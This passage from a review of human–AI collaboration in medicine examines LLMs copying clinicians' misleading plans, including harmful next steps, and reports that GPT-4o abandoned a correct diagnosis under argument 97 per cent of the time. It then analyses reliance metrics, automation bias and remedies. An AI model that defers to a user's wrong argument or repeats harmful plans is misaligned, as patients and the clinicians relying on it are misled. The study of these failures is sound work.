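- with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, which included the correct diagnosis
- with a misleading version, in which the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest, many of them harmful

In the last two conditions, the LLM had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. With the expert's input, the LLMs included the correct diagnosis more often in all 21 settings, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading input, they included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 settings. GPT-4o had the largest fall, 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

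This does not mean that LLMs resist bad input better than they use good input. The expert's list contained the answer, so an LLM could improve just by copying it. The misleading list left out the answer but was otherwise still an expert's list, so a clinician who had completely misunderstood the case might mislead the LLM more.

The LLMs also repeated many of the harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each step could cause. The table gives averages across the 21 settings.

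| Possible harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

Not all of this is copying, because an LLM may suggest a harmful step on its own. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro suggested 39 per cent of the mildly harmful steps in at least one run, but seeing the clinician's plan raised its overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point. The rise for GPT-4o was 34 percentage points.

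Penda Health also used GPT-4o in Kenya, where its task was to criticise the clinician's plan. That may have made it less likely to copy the clinician. But the physicians who checked its advice reviewed only red alerts, so their review could not measure how often it gave a bad plan a green tick.

### Remedies for the LLM

One remedy is to run the LLM several times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. The last column of the table shows which harmful steps would remain. On average, this filter kept only 73 per cent of the expert's helpful steps, and with GPT-4o it still let through 30 per cent of the steps that could cause death.

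Lopez and colleagues also tried telling three of the LLMs that the clinician was unsure, inexperienced or both. This largely restored the correct diagnoses that misleading input had removed, without losing the benefit of expert input. It also cut the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the runs from 24 to 1 per cent, but steps that could cause death fell only from 3.7 to 2.9 per cent. Clinicians who are confidently wrong will not say they are unsure, so the software would have to add the warning every time.

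More reasoning made some LLMs less susceptible to misleading input. Such input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points when it did not reason before answering, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

Reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis when challenged. In another experiment, the researchers asked each LLM to choose a final diagnosis and then argued for a different one. When GPT-4o was wrong and they argued for the correct diagnosis, it always switched. When it was right and they argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97 per cent of the time. Persuading GPT-4o to switch is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. At its reasoning settings, GPT-5 switched in response to about 27 per cent of arguments for a correct diagnosis and about 6 per cent of arguments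 for a wrong one. Persuading GPT-5 is therefore better evidence that the clinician is right, but GPT-5 also kept most of its wrong diagnoses when the researchers argued for the correct ones.

### Why a copied answer is not a second opinion

Suppose again that a clinician gets 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, an LLM gets 200 wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 380 questions. Now suppose the LLM sees the clinician's answers first and switches to the clinician's answer on half of the questions where it would have disagreed, regardless of whether the clinician is right.

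| | LLM has not seen the answers | LLM has seen the answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's errors | 200 | 250 |
| Disagreements | 380 | 190 |
| Errors that both make | 60 | 180 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 10% | 22% |

Even if a reviewer settled every disagreement correctly, 180 errors would remain instead of 60. The LLM would also agree with the clinician more often, but the clinician would have less reason to trust its agreement.

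A test of the LLM's accuracy can fail to show this loss. If the clinician made 200 errors and the LLM 300, copying in the same way would reduce the LLM's errors to 250, so the LLM would seem to have improved, but the errors they share would rise from 60 to 130. The gains from expert input in the study by Lopez and colleagues have the same problem, because an LLM scores better when it takes the correct diagnosis from a clinician's list, even though the clinician already had that diagnosis.

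### Fixing both opinions before comparing them

The remedy is to obtain the two opinions separately, store them so that neither can change, and only then compare them. The clinician records a judgement, and the LLM analyses the case in a session that does not contain that judgement. Both can work at the same time, so the clinician need not wait. Another session can then compare the answers, as long as the originals remain available. In the Stockholm breast screening trial, which offers a model for this, the two radiologists and the AI all gave their opinions before anyone discussed a case.

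Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for LLMs that are easily swayed by a clinician's opinion, in which the clinician gets the LLM's diagnoses before entering any of their own. This protects the LLM's independence but not the clinician's. To protect both, the software can hold back the LLM's answer until the clinician has recorded their own.

Having the clinician answer first may not always produce the most accurate decision. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician and nobody else will review the case, showing its answer first might prevent more errors. There is a hint of this in the Stanford-led trial's results for actionable decisions. But the clinician's answer would then no longer be a check on the AI. One way to reduce the disadvantage of having the clinician answer first is to make disagreements harder to dismiss. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists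 who reject the AI's opinion on a critical finding to write down their reasons, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion.

Even when the clinician and the LLM work separately, their opinions are not fully independent if the LLM relies on the clinician's notes, which leave out anything the clinician didn't ask about. Everett and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the physicians and the LLM the same prepared case descriptions. In a clinic, original test results and images give the LLM a better chance of detecting what the clinician overlooked, because they are less selective than notes.

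Two opinions can also share errors even if neither copies the other. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a system in which one LLM plays up to five medical specialists. Each specialist gives an opinion without seeing the others', and these opinions cannot be changed once the discussion begins. The system then drafts a joint report, which the specialists accept or criticise in up to five rounds of review. The final step uses the original opinions as well as the reviews, so the discussion cannot erase an early objection.

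The researchers tested eight LLMs on 190 published cases. The final reports scored higher than the lead specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, including factual accuracy and safety. But one of the eight LLMs gave all the scores, including those for its own reports, and its ratings of the clinical conclusion differed from physicians' by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The process also used far more computation than a single opinion, which may explain some of the improvement.

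The specialists eventually agreed on 98 per cent of the reports, but reports that took more rounds scored no better than those they accepted at once. Since the same LLM played every specialist on a case, their agreement is weak evidence that a report is correct. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may make the same errors, and they did not test whether the reports would help a physician.

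## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

If clinicians record an answer before and after seeing an AI's advice, researchers can count how often the clinicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, did this for six simulated studies with more than 300 clinicians, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings (ECGs) and three kinds of endoscopy. Each reading produced the clinician's first opinion, the AI's opinion and the clinician's final decision. Clinicians were also asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 6 before and after the advice. In at least five of the studies the AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy, usually at about 80 per cent.

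### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Each of the three judgements can be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. In pattern 011, for example, the clinician was wrong, the AI was right, and the clinician switched to the right answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts for the same six studies. The table adds them up.

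| Pattern | First opinion | AI | Final decision | Readings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 10,751 | Both were right and the answer stood |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 105 | The clinician dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 1,558 | The clinician rejected wrong advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 315 | Over-reliance |
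| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 889 | The clinician accepted a correction |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,693 | Under-reliance |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 71 | The clinician corrected an error that the AI shared |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1,259 | Both were wrong and the answer stood |

The three endoscopy studies supplied 84 per cent of the 16,641 readings, so the totals mostly describe endoscopy. The clinician and the AI disagreed in 4,455 readings, or 27 per cent. If N011 is the number of readings with pattern 011, and so on, three rates describe what clinicians did in those disagreements:

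- **Deference**, the share of disagreements in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, is (N011 + N100) ÷ (N011 + N010 + N100 + N101).
- **The over-reliance rate**, the share of wrong advice that changed a right answer, is N100 ÷ (N100 + N101).
- **The under-reliance rate**, the share of right advice that failed to change a wrong answer, is N010 ÷ (N010 + N011).

Cabitza and colleagues put deference at 28 per cent after weighting the studies, ranging from 13 per cent for MRI to 44 per cent for X-rays. In the raw counts, the over-reliance rate was 17 per cent and the under-reliance rate was 66 per cent. Clinicians made 3,372 errors in their final decisions. They had rejected correct advice in half of these and followed wrong advice in only 9 per cent. Most of the rest were errors that the AI shared. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*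 (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that rejecting good advice is the bigger problem.

The comparison reflects less badly on the clinicians than it seems to, because anyone who rarely changes an answer will reject a lot of right advice and follow little wrong advice, even if they choose at random which advice to follow. The clinicians showed some skill, since they followed right advice 34 per cent of the time and wrong advice 17 per cent of the time.

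The paper's measures of bias do not separate reluctance from poor judgement either. Its automation bias score is the logarithm of the odds of pattern 100 divided by the odds of pattern 101, and its self-anchoring score does the same with 010 and 011. A score above zero indicates bias. The pooled scores were −1.50 and 0.70, from which Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible. In the earlier example, however, an expert and a tool disagree on 380 of 1,000 cases, and the tool is right in 240 of those. An expert who switched to the tool's answer in a random 28 per cent of the disagreements would score about −1.0 and 1.1, and so would also appear free of automation bias despite having no ability to recognise bad advice.

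Some of the paper's figures conflict. The bias scores above are from its table, but those in the text are −1.83 and 0.56. AI advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and by 3.5 according to the text. Accuracy calculated from the raw counts rose from 76.5 to 79.7 per cent, or 3.2 points, which is closer to the figure in the text. The direction of each result is the same in all versions.

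In all six studies, clinicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so under-reliance may be less common where the AI answers first. The two errors also affect patients differently, because following wrong advice creates a new mistake, while rejecting right advice leaves one that the clinician would have made anyway.

### Why the main score is so low

Cabitza and colleagues combine the patterns into one score, which they call appropriate reliance and recommend for design, training and regulation:

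Appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) ÷ all readings

The first two terms count the disagreements that the clinician settled correctly, and the third counts the shared errors that the clinician corrected. The arrows refer to confidence, so a reading in which all three judgements are right counts only if the clinician became more confident, and one in which all three are wrong counts only if the clinician became less confident. The pooled score was 28 per cent. On the researchers' scale, 60 per cent or more is excellent, 20 to 30 per cent is poor, and anything below 20 per cent means that corrective measures are needed.

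The score is low largely because of how it is defined. All three judgements were right in 65 per cent of readings, and each of these readings counts against the clinician unless the clinician's confidence rose. Confidence that began at 6 out of 6 could not rise. If the clinicians had settled all 4,455 disagreements correctly and never changed their confidence, they would have scored 27 per cent, which is still "poor". The score can also fall when a hospital buys a better tool, because an accurate clinician and an accurate tool disagree less often.

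There is a case for including confidence in the score, because the AI's agreement was a good reason for clinicians to feel surer of their first answers. Those answers were right 89 per cent of the time when the AI agreed, compared with 76.5 per cent overall. But to score well, clinicians have to become more confident when they and the AI are both right, and less confident when both are wrong. The AI agrees with them in either case, so they would need information beyond its answer to tell the two apart.

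The lowest score, 17 per cent for the ECG study, may result from missing data. It was the only score low enough to call for corrective measures. Calculating the score from the study's counts without the two confidence terms gives exactly that figure, 143 of 840 readings. Cabitza and colleagues had confidence results from only five of the six studies, so the ECG study was probably the one without them. If so, the 415 ECG readings in which everyone was right could not have counted toward the score.

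### What it takes to beat the tool

The clinicians in the six studies correctly settled 55 per cent of their disagreements with the AI. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have settled 58 per cent correctly.

The 1,000-case example shows how these two results differ. The expert alone makes 300 errors and the tool makes 200. If the expert accepts the tool's answer in a random 28 per cent of their 380 disagreements, this corrects 67 errors and introduces 39, a net reduction of 28. Each further percentage point removes one more error on balance, until the expert always defers and makes the same 200 errors as the tool.

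| How the expert responds to disagreement | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Yields at random in 28% of cases | 67 | 39 | 272 |
| Follows 34% of right advice and 17% of wrong advice | 83 | 24 | 241 |
| Always yields | 240 | 140 | 200 |
| Follows 60% of right advice and 17% of wrong advice | 144 | 24 | 180 |

The third row uses the rates from the six studies. With those clinicians' ability to tell good advice from bad, the expert would gain twice as much as by yielding at random, but would still make 41 more errors than the tool.

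If the expert always keeps an answer that the tool shares, the final decision differs from the tool's only when the expert rejects its advice. The expert therefore beats the tool only if they reject wrong advice in more cases (N101) than they reject right advice (N010). Similarly, they do better than they would have done alone only if they switch to a right answer in more cases (N011) than they switch to a wrong one (N100). Campagner and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for beating both the tool and the unaided expert. If the tool is more accurate than the unaided expert, meeting the first condition guarantees the second.

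An expert who rejects advice at random cannot be more accurate than a tool that is better than they are, because most of the advice they disagree with is right, and so most of what they reject will be right too. In the example, an expert who follows 17 per cent of the wrong advice has to follow just over half of the right advice to be more accurate than the tool.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in the six studies and in a seventh, in which 21 endoscopists, helped by a real AI, judged 504 video clips of bowel growths.

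| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
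| Endoscopy, bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians with the AI were more accurate than both clinicians alone and the AI alone only in the last three studies, the same three in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The X-ray study had the largest gain, but it included only seven specialists, who read just 12 images. Its clinicians also changed some answers that matched the AI's, correcting 10 errors and introducing 16.

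Campagner and colleagues call the other four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts do not fit that explanation well, because clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements. They did worse than the AI because they rejected more right advice than wrong advice. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is wrong less often, so clinicians have fewer chances to do better than it.

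The ulcerative colitis study shows that clinicians working with an AI can outperform both the AI and unaided clinicians without relying on the AI especially well. The clinicians accepted only 174 of the AI's 519 valid corrections. They still did better with the AI because they rejected 494 of its 635 pieces of wrong advice and were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

### Why people discount advice

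Psychologists have studied this reluctance in judge-advisor experiments. One person, the judge, estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise their own. The weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). A judge who says 300 kilometres, is told 400 and settles on 330 has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

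Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight given to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Averaging two independent estimates usually gives a more accurate one, so a weight near 0.5 makes sense when neither person is known to be better. Giving advice less weight than that because one prefers one's own view is called egocentric discounting.

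These weights resemble the 28 per cent deference in the clinical studies but measure something different. A judge can move 30 per cent of the way towards every piece of advice, whereas a clinician with a yes-or-no diagnosis has to keep it or reverse it. Compromising on a number helps even when the adviser is no more accurate than the judge, because their errors partly cancel out, but reversing a diagnosis helps only if the adviser is more likely to be right about that patient.

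Researchers have proposed several reasons why people discount advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two, that people anchor on their first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* attributes discounting to confidence in the first answer combined with little trust in the advice. If people discounted advice only because they didn't know how good the adviser was, telling them should solve the problem.

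*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use advice in two experiments with 89 participants. Participants watched moving dots for half a second, estimated their direction and rated their own confidence. They then saw the estimate and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, gave a final answer and saw the correct one. The advisers differed in accuracy, average confidence, and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. In the second experiment, participants also received descriptions of their own abilities and each adviser's.

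Participants gave better advisers more weight, and this generally improved their answers. They still relied too heavily on their own judgement, even when told how accurate they and their advisers were. This made their answers less accurate than they could have been, especially with the better advisers. Judging dots is very different from diagnosing patients, but the result suggests that displaying a tool's accuracy will not be enough to stop clinicians from giving its advice too little weight.

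### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

The best-known review of this question is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments in many fields. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The seven clinical studies show the same pattern.

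*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind that meta-analysis and argues that the original conclusion is too pessimistic, because the experimenters paid too little attention to whether people could learn from experience with the AI. This is a fair objection to experiments in which participants never learn the correct answer. But feedback may not be enough, because Zonca and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer every time and still underused good advice.

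A newer analysis looks only at health care. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a physician in Hindustan Times, reports that across 52 studies clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. The piece does not name the analysis, but it is probably the one by Liu and colleagues. As described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, that analysis also covered 52 studies and found that teams beat both less often than expected. Liu and colleagues found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. That gives some support to showing advice early, although a hand-off is not necessarily the same as asking the clinician to answer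 first.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians working with an LLM did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. These findings can be consistent with *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from teaming, because a team that improves on the clinician alone may still do worse than the AI alone, as in the melanoma experiment. Few of the 140 studies measured patient outcomes.

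Being good at settling disagreements doesn't help when a clinician and an LLM make the same mistake. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that, before adopting an LLM, a hospital use its own cases to measure how often clinicians and the LLM are both wrong. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan unaided, the LLM would work from the same information, and reviewers would sort the cases by whether both, only one or neither was right. In their example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5 per cent and the LLM in 7.5 per cent. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, 2.1 times as many.

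The same calculation for the seven clinical studies gives ratios from 1.0 for the X-rays to 2.4 for the endoscopy study of inflammation. The study of bowel growths had a ratio of 2.1, yet its clinicians and AI still did better together than either did alone.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an LLM if the ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, and collecting more cases if the result is inconclusive. This would be hard to do in practice, because shared errors are rare. They estimate that a clinician and an LLM whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Experts would have to establish the right answer in every case, and Amoei and colleagues want the audit repeated after each major update to the LLM.

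## What happens when the advice is wrong or the tool is removed

A study that uses an accurate tool gives clinicians few chances to follow bad advice. Researchers who want to see how clinicians respond to bad advice therefore usually make the tool's output wrong in chosen cases and measure how much worse people do.

### Planted errors in medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested grade for each and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

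| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment that did have an unaided baseline. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced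 the biased model, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

Experience gave the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment some protection against wrong AI advice, and the effect was stronger in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

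With so few readers, the exact numbers are unreliable. The false alarms included harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which an expert may recognise at once. The choice between two neighbouring BI-RADS grades is often less clear, which could be why the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment still chose the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was misleading.

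### Wrong advice from a language model

An LLM can give a wrong diagnosis together with fluent reasons for it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how such advice affects physicians in a randomised trial, planned in *Trust or Verify?* and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them saw the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

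Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed ones.

The effect on the flawed cases was probably much larger than 14 points, because the other three cases contained no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been closer to 40 points among physicians who read the flawed advice.

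However, Qazi's trial had no group without an LLM, so the gap does not measure harm alone. In the Stanford-led trial, physicians scored 7 to 10 points higher with sound LLM advice than with their usual resources. On the flawed cases, Qazi's second group lacked that kind of help and also received misleading advice.

A later test may expose a wrong diagnosis, but there is less time for that in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with brain injuries. In a 2026 preprint, researchers tested how 225 physicians responded to harmful advice in this setting.

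### Advice that the results contradict

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians stop trusting a tool once they see how patients fare. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient recovered.

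The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
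|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end. Those who got the useless drug also thought it worked. The physicians averaged more than ten years of experience, yet showed the same pattern as the ordinary internet users in an earlier study by the same team.

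In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. Because the drug worked, about 65 per cent of the first group recovered and 48 per cent of the second. Anyone who compared the two groups would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, about 70 per cent of whom recovered in each group. A hospital that judges a tool by patient outcomes can make the same mistake if staff act on the tool's predictions.

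That does not explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The average physician there left about 26 patients untreated, and about 18 of them recovered anyway. The average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how untreated patients did.

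How much AI was to blame is less certain, because no group of physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues attributed the classification to an AI only in the new experiments, but the internet users had already made the same errors without being told this. Physicians who thought well of AI in general were no more likely to follow it.

Following an unfamiliar classification can be sensible at the start, when physicians have nothing else to go on, and most learn to work within established guidelines. But neither reason explains why they still rated the drug so differently for the two groups after 60 results.

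### How far the experiments apply to practice

Planted errors are far more common than a hospital would accept from a real tool. They made up 30 per cent of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's experiment and appeared in half of the cases for one of Qazi's groups. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists would grade about 71 per cent of mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones 62 per cent. If only 5 per cent were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, those figures would rise to 80 and 77 per cent.

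Clinicians might respond to wrong advice differently in practice than participants do in laboratory studies. People who see a tool make many errors can grow suspicious of it, while those who have seen it get hundreds of cases right may stop checking it. The laboratory results could therefore overstate how often wrong advice causes harm in practice and understate how readily clinicians accept it.

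Written cases can also make wrong advice seem more or less harmful than it would be in practice. A physician reading one cannot examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose the error. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on advice to physicians, acknowledges that a web-based test cannot fully reproduce the risk in a real decision or the discussions physicians have about patients. It also used only eight cases, and its participants were less experienced than physicians in general. On the other hand, Qazi's participants had more than 12 minutes for each case, without interruption. Fewer people might find time to check the advice in a crowded emergency department.

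Studies also differ in what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would probably have given the same answer without AI, as some physicians did in the simulated primary care consultations.

Figures from everyday practice are rarer. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These clinicians did much better than Dratsch's radiologists, but a doctor can check a heart rhythm quickly on the tracing itself, and this software has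 been around for decades.

Most of the planted errors are wrong statements, but a tool can also mislead by omission, as early mammography software apparently did when it left cancers unmarked.

### What a remedy has to achieve

The simplest way to stop people following wrong advice is to make them distrust all advice, but that also makes them reject advice that is right. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and a share e of its answers is wrong. A remedy lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers by w percentage points and of right answers by r points. Their decisions become more accurate only if

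e × w > (1 − e) × r

If half the advice is wrong, w only has to be larger than r, but if a twentieth is wrong, w has to be more than 19 times as large. A remedy that does well in an experiment full of planted errors could therefore make decisions worse when the tool is usually right. The remedy might still make sense where following wrong advice is much more dangerous than rejecting a correction.

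### Explanations

Clinicians in Jabbour's study mostly did not notice when an AI's reason for its answer was bad, even though they could see the reason. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites other work in which explanations failed to solve the problem and sometimes made people worse at spotting mistakes.

Explanations also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant and could have come from seeing the scans a third time.

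A map that highlights where the AI found its evidence does not show whether the AI interpreted that evidence correctly. If the AI mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the map will highlight the shadow, as a reader would expect if the diagnosis were right.

*Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on a randomised trial, describes how misleading written explanations from AI made junior medical students significantly less accurate. Correct explanations were not significantly better than none, so for these beginners the explanations seem to have been more of a risk than a protection. The result might not hold for specialists, because students may lack the knowledge to judge an explanation.

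### Confidence scores and warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, tested two kinds of warning together, one about the tool in general and one about the case at hand. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

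Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 14. This is among the better results for any remedy, but it comes from a trial in which half the advice was wrong. If the warnings helped only on the flawed cases, they raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. The same benefit would raise the average score by less than 1 point with a tool that was wrong in one case out of 20. The overall score also can't show whether an amber or red light led physicians to reject some sound advice.

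The coloured light is a second opinion on the first AI. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the three other LLMs had a good chance of noticing them. LLMs may be less likely to catch a mistake that they tend to make themselves, and a green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light. Repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own would help test this.

The benchmark figure probably contributed less than the light, though the trial did not separate their effects. People cannot tell from an average which recommendation is wrong. In Zonca and colleagues' moving-dot experiments, people misused advice even when they knew how accurate it was.

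A warning system can also cause errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which false alerts led to more prescribing errors overall.

### Training

All the physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training in how to evaluate an LLM's output, but the flawed advice still misled many of them. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

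General lessons about AI may be too far removed from specific decisions to help clinicians. *Do as AI say* suggests letting them practise on selected cases that show a particular tool's strengths and weaknesses, but says how best to do this is an open question. The practice cases have to include errors like those the tool will make later. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were instead taught that the tool was reliable, because its first ten suggestions were all correct.

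Training in research methods might help more with the problem that Vinas and colleagues studied. Someone with experience of clinical trials might think to withhold the drug from some "highly sensitive" patients, which is the only way to learn how these patients do without it. Vinas and colleagues suggest testing whether such experience helps.

### Steps that make people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tried to prevent people from accepting an answer without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants chose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it, which the researchers call cognitive forcing.

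Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with the extra steps than with explanations alone, but they also liked and trusted the system less. The designs that most reduced this error tended to be the least popular. Hospital staff can get round a step they dislike, for example by typing anything into a box to unlock the answer.

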